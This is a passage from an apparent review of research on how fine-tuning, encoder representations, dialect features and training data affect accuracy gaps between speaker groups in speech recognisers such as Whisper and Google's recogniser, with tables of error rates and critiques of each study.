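Fine-tuning on standard Dutch lowered both groups' error rates by 20% when people talked to a machine, which narrowed the absolute gap but left the relative gap unchanged. When people read aloud, it helped neither group, and both gaps grew slightly. The large gains that Shekoufandeh and colleagues found for children therefore probably came from something specific to the JASMIN recordings, possibly the voices, the texts or the recording conditions. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different sizes of Whisper.

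The measured gap also depends heavily on the reference group. Native teenagers had the lowest error rate of JASMIN's five groups. For read speech, the other four groups' average gap to the teenagers rose from 21.1 to 24.5 points, or from 83% to 110% in relative terms. For speech to a machine, it fell from 18.9 to 13.7 points, or from 46% to 37%.

Patel and colleagues also measured the gap to native adults reading broadcast news in the Spoken Dutch Corpus, whose WER fell from 17.1% to 7.8%. The average gap between these adults and all five JASMIN groups rose from 25.3 to 34.2 points, and the relative gap from 148% to 438%. (The paper prints 24.9 for the second absolute gap, but its error rates give 34.2.) Much of this increase reflects the match between the news readings and the training data, which came from the same corpus. A developer who fine-tunes on whatever speech is easiest to get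 could still widen the gap in the same way.

### Calls to two Scottish services

Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, compared two groups with almost equal amounts of training data. They collected phone and online calls from an advice charity in north-east Scotland and a housing association in the south-east. Most callers and advisers had Scottish accents, but the two areas have distinct dialects. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Whisper large-v3 on 47 hours of the charity's calls and another on 46 hours of the housing association's, then tested both on about five more hours from each service.

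| Training | WER, north-east | WER, south-east | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 22.2% | 11.4 | 51% |
| North-east calls | 24.0% | 20.8% | 3.2 | 15% |
| South-east calls | 30.8% | 17.3% | 13.5 | 78% |

Each model improved on both sets of calls, but training on the worse-served region shrank both gaps, while training on the better-served region widened them. If each service used the model trained on its own calls, the gap would be 6.7 points, or 39%.

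For each region, fine-tuning on the other region's calls produced 29% of the improvement that fine-tuning on its own calls did. The share was similar in the Artie experiment, at about a third, but the Scottish estimate has the advantage that the model had not trained on any of these calls before.

Dialect accounts for only part of the remaining 71%. The charity's callers asked about debts, benefits and immigration, while the housing association's asked about waiting lists and neighbours, so each model also learned the vocabulary of one service. The fine-tuned models picked up the transcribers' style too, writing "10.30" for the spoken words "half past 10" and keeping the false starts that the original Whisper removed. Matching that style can lower the WER on calls transcribed in the same way, even if the models recognise Scottish speech no better.

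### Google's search for African American English

In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google (2023) found a way to fine-tune a recogniser on millions of recordings from a group for which they had almost no transcribed speech. The recogniser had 120 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and they wanted to improve its recognition of short spoken queries. Only 5% of their transcribed queries came from southern states, and their software classified only about 2% of those as African American English (AAE).

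They first trained a classifier, a program that scores a recording from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be AAE. Its examples of AAE were about 20 hours of interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public research collection, and 23 hours from YouTube. Its counterexamples were 18 hours of Mainstream American English (MAE) from YouTube and US recordings from Common Voice.

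The researchers then ran the classifier on a huge store of untranscribed queries, using rough location as a second filter. They kept queries that scored at least 0.7: 2.8 million from southern regions where AAE is common and 5.6 million from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. A teacher recogniser with 600 million parameters transcribed these queries, and the researchers trained the smaller recogniser on the transcripts.

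People transcribed a separate set of queries for testing. The AAE test queries had high classifier scores and the MAE ones had scores below 0.4, so "MAE" here covers any speech with a low AAE score.

| Test queries | Fine-tuning | WER, MAE | WER, AAE | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 1.3 | 25.0% |
| Southern | All AAE queries | 5.2% | 6.0% | 0.8 | 15.4% |
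| Big-city | None | 4.3% | 6.6% | 2.3 | 53.5% |
| Big-city | All AAE queries | 4.4% | 6.4% | 2.0 | 45.5% |

Garg and colleagues lead with the fall in the relative gap from 25.0% to 15.4%, which they describe as a 38.5% reduction in disparity. For AAE speakers, this meant an error rate half a percentage point lower, or one fewer error in every 200 words. On the big-city queries, their error rate fell by 0.2 points and the relative gap by only 15%.

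Both gaps narrowed because the AAE error rate fell while the MAE rate hardly moved. Google's recogniser was already good at MAE queries and was given no new ones in fine-tuning. In the Dutch and Facebook experiments, the better-served groups supplied training data too, and their error rates fell along with everyone else's. Google's result also depended on the learning rate. At the rate used in the original training, fine-tuning lowered the AAE error rate only to 6.2% and raised the MAE rate to 5.3%. Cutting the learning rate to a third lowered both error rates.

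The same classifier chose the training and test queries, so the results apply only to speech that it recognises as AAE. That may be a minority of AAE. Garg and colleagues report that the classifier found 94.7% of the AAE queries in a human-checked set of 100 queries, but only 37.1% in another checked set of 200 and 30.6% in their full labelled set. They don't explain the difference. AAE also varies by region, age and gender, as Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) stress in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*. Garg and colleagues suggest testing on AAE that the classifier did not select.

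Another weakness is that when the teacher mistranscribed an AAE speaker, the smaller recogniser learned the mistake as the correct transcript. Garg and colleagues don't give the teacher's error rate on AAE, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it could be one reason millions of queries brought such a small improvement.

### The matched-phrase test

AAE and MAE speakers may ask about different things, which could make their error rates differ. To reduce this problem, Garg and colleagues compared the same phrases in both sets of test queries, much as Koenecke and colleagues had done with interviews.

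The researchers listed every sequence of two or three words in the human transcripts and kept those that appeared in both the AAE and MAE sets. They paired each AAE query containing a shared phrase with an MAE query containing the same phrase. They then lined up the recogniser's output with the human transcript and counted only the errors inside the phrase.

On phrases that appear in both sets, the original recogniser had a WER of 1.2% for MAE and 2.1% for AAE, a gap of 0.9 points, or 75% in relative terms. After fine-tuning, the rates were 1.3% and 1.8%, a gap of 0.5 points, or 38%. The error rates are low because shared phrases tend to be common ones. Since the words were the same, the improvement suggests that the recogniser got better at the sounds of AAE and did not just learn new vocabulary. In one AAE query, the original recogniser transcribed "car" as "cough", and the fine-tuned one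 got it right.

The evidence is thin, however. Garg and colleagues found 2,567 shared phrases, which would contain between 5,100 and 7,700 words, so a fall from 2.1% to 1.8% means only about 15 to 23 fewer errors. They published no margin of error. Part of the narrowing also comes from the slight rise for MAE. The words around a shared phrase can still differ, and a recogniser uses them to transcribe the phrase.

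### Southern and big-city recordings

Garg and colleagues also fine-tuned separate models on the Southern and big-city queries.

| Training queries | Number (millions) | Southern test: MAE | Southern test: AAE | Relative gap | Big-city test: MAE | Big-city test: AAE | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 53.5% |
| Both sets | 8.5 | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 45.5% |
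| Big-city only | 5.5 | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 45.5% |
| Southern only | 3 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 42.2% |

Training on Southern queries alone gave the smallest gap on both tests. On the Southern test, the absolute gap fell by 0.7 points, from 1.3 to 0.6, but 0.3 points of that came from the error rate for MAE rising from 5.2% to 5.5%. If the MAE rate had stayed at 5.2%, the relative gap would have been 17.3%, wider than after training on both sets. Training on both sets also gave AAE speakers a slightly lower error rate on this test, 6.0% against 6.1%, so a developer who picked the model with the smallest gap would have picked one that was less accurate for both groups.

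Garg and colleagues concluded that simply adding data does not help and that developers need to select it by location and classifier score. The results support a weaker version of this. Three million Southern queries lowered the AAE error rate on the Southern test more than 5.5 million big-city queries did, but the two sets did equally well on the big-city test. The Southern advantage might therefore come from a match between the regions of the training and test speakers, or from a higher proportion of real AAE among the Southern queries, since the classifier makes mistakes and AAE is more common in the South. The differences were 0.1 or 0.2 points, with no margins of error, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

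### African American English with newer models

Whisper gained much more from AAE recordings than Google's recogniser did. In *Gumbel-BEARD* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on CORAAL lowered the WER on test recordings from 18.69% to 11.70% for Whisper small, and from 17.09% to 9.81% for Whisper medium. Those are reductions of 37% and 43%, compared with 8% on Google's Southern queries. Adding a stage of training on untranscribed audio lowered the error rates further, to 11.01% and 9.25%.

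Whisper's error rate on these recordings started much higher, so it had more room to fall. The training and test recordings also came from the same collection, as in the Dutch experiment. The researchers did not report a matching test on MAE, so neither the absolute nor the relative gap can be calculated. A 43% fall in the error rate for AAE speakers would narrow the relative gap only if the rate for MAE speakers fell by a smaller percentage.

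Harris, Mgbahurike and Yang, in *Modeling Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, set out to compare the effects of fine-tuning by dialect and gender together. They collected 14 hours of podcasts in four varieties: AAE, Chicano English (spoken by many Mexican Americans), Spanglish (a mixture of Spanish and English) and standard American English. Speakers of nonstandard varieties corrected the transcripts. The paper gives error rates before fine-tuning and leaves the results of fine-tuning for later work. The rates for Whisper are still useful because they show how much variation a single figure per dialect can leave out.

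| Variety | WER, men | WER, women | WER, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 35.5% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Chicano English | 44.4% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| Spanglish | 31.7% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| Standard American English | 24.4% | 29.4% | 27.9% |

The gap between AAE and standard English was 41.5 points (141%) among women and 11.1 points (45%) among men. If the overall AAE error rate is an average over all the words, it is so close to the women's rate that women must have supplied roughly nine tenths of the AAE speech. Fine-tuning on this data would therefore mean fine-tuning mostly on women's speech, and the men's figure is based on very little speech.

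The ranking also depends on the recogniser. HuBERT, an earlier pretrained model, had a lower WER for Chicano English (25.5%) than for standard English (27.3%), while Whisper did much worse on Chicano English. The transcribers started from Whisper's drafts, which may have lowered its measured error rates. The 14 hours of audio cover eight combinations of dialect and gender, so each has less than two hours on average, and a few difficult podcasts could change its WER considerably.

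Harris and colleagues planned to compare ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a common type of adapter. Swain, Van Zee and Søgaard (2024) found in *On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition* that LoRA slightly increased disparities. Kolluri and colleagues' adapters also widened one relative gap in Fair-Speech.

### Impaired speech

The clearest case of pooled training shrinking relative gaps is the 2026 experiment on impaired speech. Nguyen and colleagues divided 124 new speakers into four groups by how well Whisper large-v3 transcribed them without fine-tuning, then compared the errors of a different recogniser, Parakeet, before and after fine-tuning. Using separate recognisers for grouping and measurement avoids a bias, because the speakers with a recogniser's worst results would tend to do better on a second test, even if the recogniser hadn't changed. The figures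 below cover only sentences absent from the training data.

| Group (Whisper's CER) | Speakers | CER before | CER after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.38% | 1.91% | 20% |
| 5 to 15% | 38 | 5.57% | 4.04% | 27% |
| 15 to 30% | 23 | 17.00% | 10.89% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.88% | 30.62% | 41% |

Fine-tuning removed a larger share of errors for groups that were harder to understand. The absolute gap between the easiest and hardest groups fell from 49.5 to 28.7 points. The relative gap fell from about 2,080% to 1,500%, meaning the hardest group's error rate went from about 22 times the easiest group's to 16 times. The easiest group's reduction in errors could be due to chance, since its margins of error before and after fine-tuning overlap.

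The pattern was similar when the researchers grouped a panel of 41 new speakers by medical condition. The CER fell from 7.51% to 4.76% for people with Parkinson's disease, and from 20.37% to 8.49% for people with cerebral palsy. The absolute gap shrank from 12.9 to 3.7 points and the relative gap from 171% to 78%. These figures came from a stronger model, made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned ones. However, the two groups had only 11 and 9 speakers, and many of the test sentences had probably appeared in training.

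Nguyen and colleagues tested only speakers with impairments, so they could not measure the gap between these speakers and those without impairments, which is the gap that matters most to users of voice assistants and dictation software. For the group whose speech was hardest to recognise, the fine-tuned recogniser still got three in ten characters wrong on new sentences.

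## Why does everyone improve while the ranking of groups stays the same?

Much of what a recogniser learns in fine-tuning helps every speaker, and an improvement that everyone shares can't change which group has the most errors. Error rates become equal only if the worse-served group loses a much larger fraction of its errors than the better-served one, which rarely happens. Experiments suggest this is partly because speech encoders represent some groups' speech less consistently, and training on more of that speech doesn't easily correct the inconsistency.

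### How large a cut does parity take?

Call the worse-served group's error rate W and the better-served group's B, and suppose fine-tuning removes a fraction w of the first and b of the second. The new ratio between them is:

new ratio = (W / B) × (1 − w) / (1 − b)

If each round of fine-tuning removes the same fraction of both groups' errors, the ratio between their error rates stays the same. For example, if the rates start at 20% and 10%, five rounds that each remove 30% of errors leave 3.4% and 1.7%. The absolute gap falls from 10 percentage points to 1.7, but the first group's error rate is still twice the second's.

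For the two groups to end up equal, W(1 − w) must equal B(1 − b), which gives:

w = 1 − (B / W) × (1 − b)

If the better group's error rate falls by 30%, from 10% to 7%, the other group's rate has to fall by 65%, from 20% to 7%, to match it. Any cut between 30% and 65% narrows the relative gap but leaves the ranking unchanged. The more the better group improves, the larger the cut the other group needs. It would need a 50% cut if the better group did not improve at all, and a 90% cut if the better group's errors fell by 80%. In the Dutch experiment, native children's error rate fell by 81%. The non-native adults' rate fell by 67%, but would have had to fall by 88% to match the children's.

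### Shared and group-specific gains

Two subtractions give the shared and group-specific parts of a group's improvement:

shared gain = error rate before fine-tuning − error rate after training on another group

group-specific gain = error rate after training on another group − error rate after training on its own group

The calls to two Scottish services are a convenient example because the amounts of training data were nearly equal.

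| Callers | WER before | After training on the other region | After training on their own region | Shared gain (points) | Group-specific gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-east | 33.6% | 30.8% | 24.0% | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| South-east | 22.2% | 20.8% | 17.3% | 1.4 | 3.5 |

The north-east callers gained about twice as much as the south-east callers in both columns, but they started with many more errors. Relative to the starting error rates, the shared gain was 8% for the north-east and 6% for the south-east, and the group-specific gain was 20% for the north-east and 16% for the south-east. The better-served south-east's group-specific gain offset most of the north-east's. The north-east's error rate fell by 29%, but it would have had to fall by 49% to match the south-east's 17.3%.

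Pooled training works in much the same way, because it includes every group's recordings, so each group can get both kinds of gain. Google's fine-tuning on AAE alone narrowed the relative gap because other speakers gained almost nothing from it.

The split is only an estimate because it depends on which other group supplies the recordings, as in the Artie experiment. It also depends on differences other than accent, such as the vocabulary of one Scottish service.

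### Shifted sounds and scattered sounds

Each vector an encoder produces is a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Ideally, all the points for one phoneme (a basic speech sound, such as the "t" in "tin") lie close together and far from the points for other phonemes. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, describe two ways this can go wrong for a group of speakers. In systematic error, the group's points for a phoneme are centred in a different place from other people's. In random error, they are centred in the right place but more scattered.

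They illustrate the difference with a drawing of two phonemes, two groups and a straight line that separates the phonemes. If one group's points are more scattered, more of them land on the wrong side of the line, even when the line is in the best place. If that group's points are shifted instead, a line fitted mostly to the other group's speech is in the wrong place for them, and moving it helps.

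A made-up example shows how differently the two kinds of error respond to training. Suppose a single number represents each sound, and two phonemes are equally common. Group A's values for each phoneme follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on −1 for one phoneme and +1 for the other.

| Group B's sounds | Boundary between phonemes | Errors, group A | Errors, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
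| Same as group A's | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Shifted by 0.5 | 0 | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Shifted by 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shifted by 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Twice as scattered | 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With a shift, moving the boundary to 0.25 makes the groups' error rates equal but slightly raises group A's. A recogniser that can distinguish the two accents could avoid that increase by using a different boundary for each. With scatter, the boundary is already in the best place, so more recordings from group B would not improve it. The encoder has to change so that it relies on features of the sound that vary less between utterances.

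Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder, so in principle it could reduce scatter. But the corrections from thousands of recordings add up when a group's sounds are all off in the same direction, and partly cancel out when the sounds are off in different directions.

### Probing six encoders

To find out which kind of error is more common, Herron and colleagues used voice commands from the Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset, whose recordings are clean and similar in quality. They kept 951 speakers, with labels for gender, age (children or adults) and dialect (native, Latino or Asian). Only 98 speakers also had an ethnicity label, either Caucasian or African American. In each comparison they left out speakers who were unusual in some other respect, so that children, for example, did not affect the comparison of men and women.

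The six encoders were two sizes of WavLM, two versions of wav2vec 2.0, DeCoAR 2.0 and the encoder from Whisper medium. All except Whisper's were trained on audio without transcripts, so the researchers fine-tuned those five for speech recognition on recordings from 1,500 Common Voice speakers.

An alignment program then found where each phoneme occurred, and the researchers took 30 examples of each of the 25 most common phonemes from every speaker. They kept the encoders frozen and trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a phoneme from its vector. They trained some probes on a single group and others on a balanced mix of groups with the same total number of speakers, then tested them all on new speakers. If an encoder shifts a group's phonemes, a probe trained only on that group should classify them more accurately than the balanced probe does.

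For Asian, Latino and native speakers, a probe trained on their own group did best at many of the encoders' layers, but the advantage was small and not significant for every encoder. Adults also benefited from training on their own group alone, but children and African American speakers did not. A few phonemes improved more than the rest, and they were largely the same ones in all six encoders, which is evidence that some of the shifts are real.

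The ranking hardly changed, though, whichever group a probe was trained on. Herron and colleagues found that probes were more accurate for adults than for children, for native speakers than for Latino and Asian speakers, and for white speakers than for African American speakers. The exceptions were in the earliest layers, where all the probes were inaccurate.

With balanced training, the worst dialect group scored 4.5% to 7.7% below the best, depending on the encoder. The gap was 2.7% to 4.2% for age, 1.9% to 3.5% for ethnicity and under 1% for gender. Because the probes scored about 0.9 out of 1 overall, even a 5% gap in accuracy can mean that one group has 50% more errors than the other.

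### Measuring the scatter

The researchers also measured scatter directly. For each speaker and phoneme, they calculated the distance from every example to its three nearest neighbours among that speaker's other examples of the phoneme. They preferred this to the distance from the average because one phoneme can form two tight clusters, which would look like wide scatter if measured from the average. An "r", for instance, may sound different at the start and end of a word.

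Phonemes were more scattered for children than for adults, and for African American speakers than for white speakers. By the final layers, most phonemes were also more scattered for Latino and Asian speakers than for native speakers. The groups with more scatter also had lower accuracy in the probe tests, while men and women had similar scatter and similar accuracy. In every encoder, phonemes with more scatter had lower accuracy. Herron and colleagues conclude that both kinds of error occur but that random error is probably the greater obstacle to fairness.

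This would explain why fine-tuning tends to preserve the ranking. It can correct shifts and improve how the recogniser handles the words, microphones and speaking style that all the recordings share, while still leaving higher error rates for the more scattered groups. The encoders showed the same pattern of scatter before and after the Common Voice fine-tuning.

The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. The link between scatter and accuracy is a correlation. The probes could only move boundaries in a frozen encoder, while a real recogniser's decoder is much more flexible and also uses the surrounding words. The largest encoders had about 300 million parameters, and bigger ones may behave differently. Some of the scatter may also come from the alignment program, which relied on standard American pronunciations. If a speaker drops a final "t" and the program labels part of the neighbouring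 sound as "t", the error adds to the measured scatter. Herron and colleagues acknowledge that alignment errors could affect some groups more than others.

### Removing the speaker's identity

Herron and colleagues also tested a training method meant to make recognisers fairer. During fine-tuning, extra classifiers predict the speaker from the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts the encoder to make this prediction easier from a middle layer and harder from a late one. Making it harder is called adversarial training, because the encoder's weights move in the direction that makes the classifier fail. The aim is for the late layers to represent a "t" the same way whoever says it.

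The method made no significant difference to how much a group gained from a probe trained on its own speech, except in the earliest layers, where accuracy was poor. It also had almost no effect on scatter. If anything, it slightly helped adults, native speakers and white speakers on some phonemes. These results fit the distinction between shift and scatter. Removing information about the speaker should correct shifts, but ordinary fine-tuning had already left little shift in the late layers, and the method does nothing to make one speaker's pronunciations more alike.

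### Dropped consonants and moved vowels

Linguists can often name the dialect features that cause errors, and many of these features follow rules that a recogniser could learn. One of the best-studied is consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker drops the last consonant of a group, so that "test" sounds like "tes". It occurs in many kinds of English and is common in African American English (AAE).

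Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured how two pronunciation features affected wav2vec 2.0, using 34 hours of interviews from Washington, DC. After they accounted for differences between speakers and words, reduced consonant clusters were associated with a word error rate (WER) about 3 percentage points higher. Saying "-in" for "-ing" had an effect of 3 to 4 points. Both effects were statistically significant but small compared with the gaps between groups in older recognisers, and nobody checked by ear which words the software had classed as reduced.

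Wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper seem to retain much of the information needed to recover a dropped consonant. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), Mojarad and Tang took words ending in "nt" or "nd" whose last consonant the speaker had dropped, and trained a classifier on the vectors for the remaining "n". The classifier then distinguished "nt" from "nd" in fully pronounced words with about 94% accuracy for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper small. They conclude that the encoders represent reduction as a regular variation in pronunciation, not as a missing sound.

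The test speakers were new, but many of the words had probably appeared in training. Because the encoders processed the whole utterance, the classifier may have detected familiar words instead of the missing consonant. Either kind of information would help a decoder write "went" when the speaker says "wen", so cluster reduction is a good candidate for fine-tuning.

Vowels in Appalachian English are closer to a shift in Herron and colleagues' sense, because the Southern Vowel Shift moves a set of vowels in a regular pattern. "Ride" sounds more like "rahd", and "bait" more like "bite". *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compared people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania who read the same two texts. DARLA, a speech-analysis tool from Dartmouth College, misidentified more of the Tennessee speakers' vowels, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of the errors in the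 Tennessee speech to the shift. In *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, DARLA's word error rate in the Appalachian region was 59.5% for Southern English and 47.2% for Midland English, a gap of 12.3 points, or 26% of the Midland rate.

We can't infer much about current recognisers from error rates that high. The vowel result is still encouraging, because a recogniser can learn the shifted vowels through fine-tuning on Southern speech. But it also has to identify the accent from the rest of the recording, or it may start transcribing a Pennsylvanian's "bite" as "bait".

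Fine-tuning on sound alone can't distinguish words that a speaker pronounces identically. When speakers merge the vowels in "pin" and "pen", only the surrounding words can show which they mean. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) links this merger, among other features, to errors. The study tested four commercial recognisers in 2022 on 16 people from Washington State, who read listed words in the frame "write ___ today". That frame gives no clue to the missing word, so even a perfect recogniser couldn't reliably tell "pin" from "pen" for speakers with the merger.

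The average WER was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, a gap of 5 points, or 33%. Scott and colleagues conclude that vowels are the main cause. In their counts, two vowel features coincided with 30 errors for African American speakers and 14 for white speakers, while cluster reduction coincided with 6 and 12. But the three features together coincided with only 36 of the recognisers' 6,305 errors on the African American speakers' recordings, too few to explain the gap. White speakers reduced clusters about as often as African American speakers did, so a feature can cause errors without contributing much to the difference between groups.

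### Habitual "be"

Grammar can cause errors too. In AAE, "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then, a use linguists call the habitual "be". For *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) collected 376 examples of it from interviews with Black Americans, along with 2,974 other uses of "be". Google's recogniser got 32.7% of the habitual ones right and 71.6% of the others. DeepSpeech got 8.0% and 39.2% right.

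Recognisers also made more errors on the words around a habitual "be". With Google's system, the words before it in the same utterance had a WER of 55%, compared with 37% before other uses of "be". A recogniser that gives "I'll be" a high probability may change the neighbouring words to fit. Accuracy on habitual "be" was still lower after the researchers allowed for speaking speed, background noise and the number of other words in the utterance.

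This is compatible with Koenecke and colleagues' finding that publicly available language models predicted Black speakers' sentences slightly better than white speakers' overall, because habitual "be" is rare. Martin and Tang's 376 examples came from more than 100 hours of interviews, or fewer than four an hour. Koenecke and colleagues also found a penalty for AAE grammar in individual phrases. GPT-2, an early language model, assigned a much lower probability to "he a pastor" than to "he's a pastor". In clips averaging 47 words, a linguist counted about 3.5 AAE pronunciation features per clip but only 0.5 grammatical ones, so pronunciation has many more chances to cause errors.

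A recogniser could learn habitual "be" through fine-tuning if transcribers keep it instead of correcting it to standard English. An hour of speech contains so few examples that collecting enough would require either a lot of audio or a deliberate search for them.

These learnable features are hard to reconcile with the finding that African American speakers gained nothing from a probe trained on their own group. But that finding is weak evidence about AAE in conversation, because the probes covered single phonemes in voice commands, which excludes grammar and most of the surrounding words. Very few speakers had an ethnicity label, and the label doesn't show how much AAE they used.

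### Is some speech inherently harder to recognise?

If a group's speech were harder for any listener to understand, no amount of training data would equalise error rates. Herron and colleagues take this possibility seriously, partly because their earlier study found the same biases in encoders pretrained only on languages other than English. The pretraining data contained no English, so a shortage of one group's English there can't explain the biases. But these encoders still need English recordings to learn to recognise English words, and those recordings may favour the same groups.

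The claim is most plausible for young children, whose pronunciation is less consistent from one attempt to the next, and less plausible for adults speaking their native dialect, since other speakers of the dialect understand them.

In matched-phrase tests, Koenecke and colleagues, and later Google's researchers, found higher error rates for Black or AAE speakers even when the words were identical, so harder vocabulary can't be the reason. If anything, the Black speakers' interviews should have been easier to transcribe, since they contained fewer different words than the white speakers' (5,651 versus 6,280). But the matched-phrase tests can't show whether the speech is harder for everyone or just unfamiliar to the recogniser.

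Differences within groups suggest that recognisers struggle with unfamiliar speech. Averaged over the five commercial systems, the WER was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, compared with 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The rate for Black speakers was therefore 20 points (95%) higher among men and 13 points (76%) higher among women. The Black men also used more AAE features than the Black women, at 0.13 per word compared with 0.096. However, Koenecke and colleagues note that men tend to speak more informally, with shorter and less distinct pronunciations, which could make anyone's speech harder to recognise.

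The ranking of groups can also change from one recogniser to another, as it did for Chicano English in the podcast recordings. The difficulty must therefore depend partly on the recogniser as well as the speech.

Comparisons with human listeners are less conclusive. The professional transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' clips and 11% of the white speakers'. People also had more trouble with the Black speakers' recordings, then, although the interviews came from two projects with different equipment. Removing the marked clips barely changed the recognisers' results.

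Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, found that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners on noisy recordings of second-language speakers. Some of Whisper's errors may therefore reflect sounds that people can't make out either. But its responses differed substantially from the listeners', especially in heavy noise, so people and Whisper were not failing in the same way. The comparison also doesn't measure the gap between groups.

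### Do entangled representations put a floor under the gap?

In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue mathematically that some inequality is unavoidable in encoders that mix what people say with who is speaking. Their analysis summarises each recording as one vector. Some directions in the vector space distinguish sentences, and others distinguish voices. If the two sets of directions overlap, the encoder is entangled, and a classifier that identifies the sentence also picks up some information about the voice.

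They measure the overlap with a number called leakage, written Λ, which is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. A linear probe reads one number from each vector by measuring how far it extends in a chosen direction. The disparity D is the difference between two groups' average readings when both groups say the same sentences. Averaged over many possible probes and group differences, the argument gives:

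average of D² ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

Here ρ² is the share of the probe's direction that lies among the sentence directions, δ is the distance between the two groups' average vectors, and m is the number of directions in each set, which is 8 in their tests. For Whisper large-v3, Λ is 0.51. If a probe uses only sentence directions, the typical disparity is √(0.51 / 8) times δ, or about a quarter of the distance between the groups.

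To measure leakage, the researchers used a speech synthesiser to produce 120 sentences in 24 voices and 10 speaking styles. Across ten encoders, Λ ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 and correlated with the measured disparity at 0.93. Some of this correlation is expected, because both numbers come from the same vectors and the formula links them.

The formula doesn't set a minimum difference in word error rate, because D is a difference between average readings, and a recogniser makes an error only when a reading falls on the wrong side of a boundary. In the made-up example above, group B's sounds are shifted by 0.5. If both groups' standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same shift would cause fewer than one error in a million. Two groups with identical averages can also have very different error rates if one group's sounds are more scattered. Unlike a linear probe on a summary of the whole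 recording, a real recogniser has a sequence of vectors and a decoder that can learn to compensate for accents.

An encoder's leakage is not fixed either. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained an adapter to separate the sentence and voice directions, using batches balanced across voices, and cut WavLM's leakage from 0.29 to 0.08. They then tested a simple recogniser built on WavLM with real recordings of accented English. The WER fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent group and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served. The absolute gap shrank from 12.6 to 8.6 points and the relative gap from 78% to 58%. Without the part of the training that separates the directions, the absolute gap was 10.4 points, so that part accounted for a little under half of the narrowing. Every accent group improved, but the worst-served group's error rate fell by only 18%, and it would have had to fall by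 48% to match the best-served group's new rate.

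## Does more data, or more varied data, close the gap?

More data lowers error rates for almost everyone, but enlarging a collection rarely closes a gap. "More data" can mean more hours of speech in total, more hours from the worse-served group, more speakers, or more variety among that group's speakers in region, age or style. These tend to increase together, so comparing a small collection with a large one can't show which mattered. In experiments that vary one at a time, adding speakers has usually helped more than recording the same speakers for longer. Changing a group's share of the data has had weaker and less consistent effects.

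### Sixteen recognisers from 2021 to 2025

Developers have mostly increased the total hours of training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether accent gaps shrank over the same period. They ran 16 prominent recognisers, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, they calculated the gap by subtracting the WER of a standard accent from that of the accent with the highest average WER. The standard accent was mainstream American in all but one dataset, where it was southern British.

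Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points between Irish and southern British speakers to 26 points between Vietnamese and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly with release date in only two datasets. In one of those, the system that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again with the latest releases and ended at 9.2 points, its average for the whole period.

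These are absolute gaps. The WER for American speakers was often close to 0%, so relative gaps would be very large and would change a lot with every small improvement for Americans.

The results are good evidence against a fast, dependable decline in the gap, but sixteen systems are too few to rule out a gradual one. With that number, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the gap could have shrunk moderately in some of the other six datasets. Four of the eight datasets are also parts of one collection, so they are not independent tests.

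Some new releases were much worse than older ones for particular accents. On one set of sentences, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model's for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increases across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. In one dataset the average was 11.4 points for Vietnamese accents and 3.9 for American ones. The worse-served accent had the larger average increase in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a 30% relative rise adds 6 points to a WER of 20% but only 1.5 points to a WER of 5%.

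Metzger and colleagues blame the choice of benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare systems. The technical reports for these 16 systems describe 61 English evaluations, only 12 of which used a dataset designed to include varied accents. Developers would therefore notice if a new system did worse on American speech, but could easily miss a large increase in errors for Nkore speakers. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not show that systems tested on more accents had smaller gaps.

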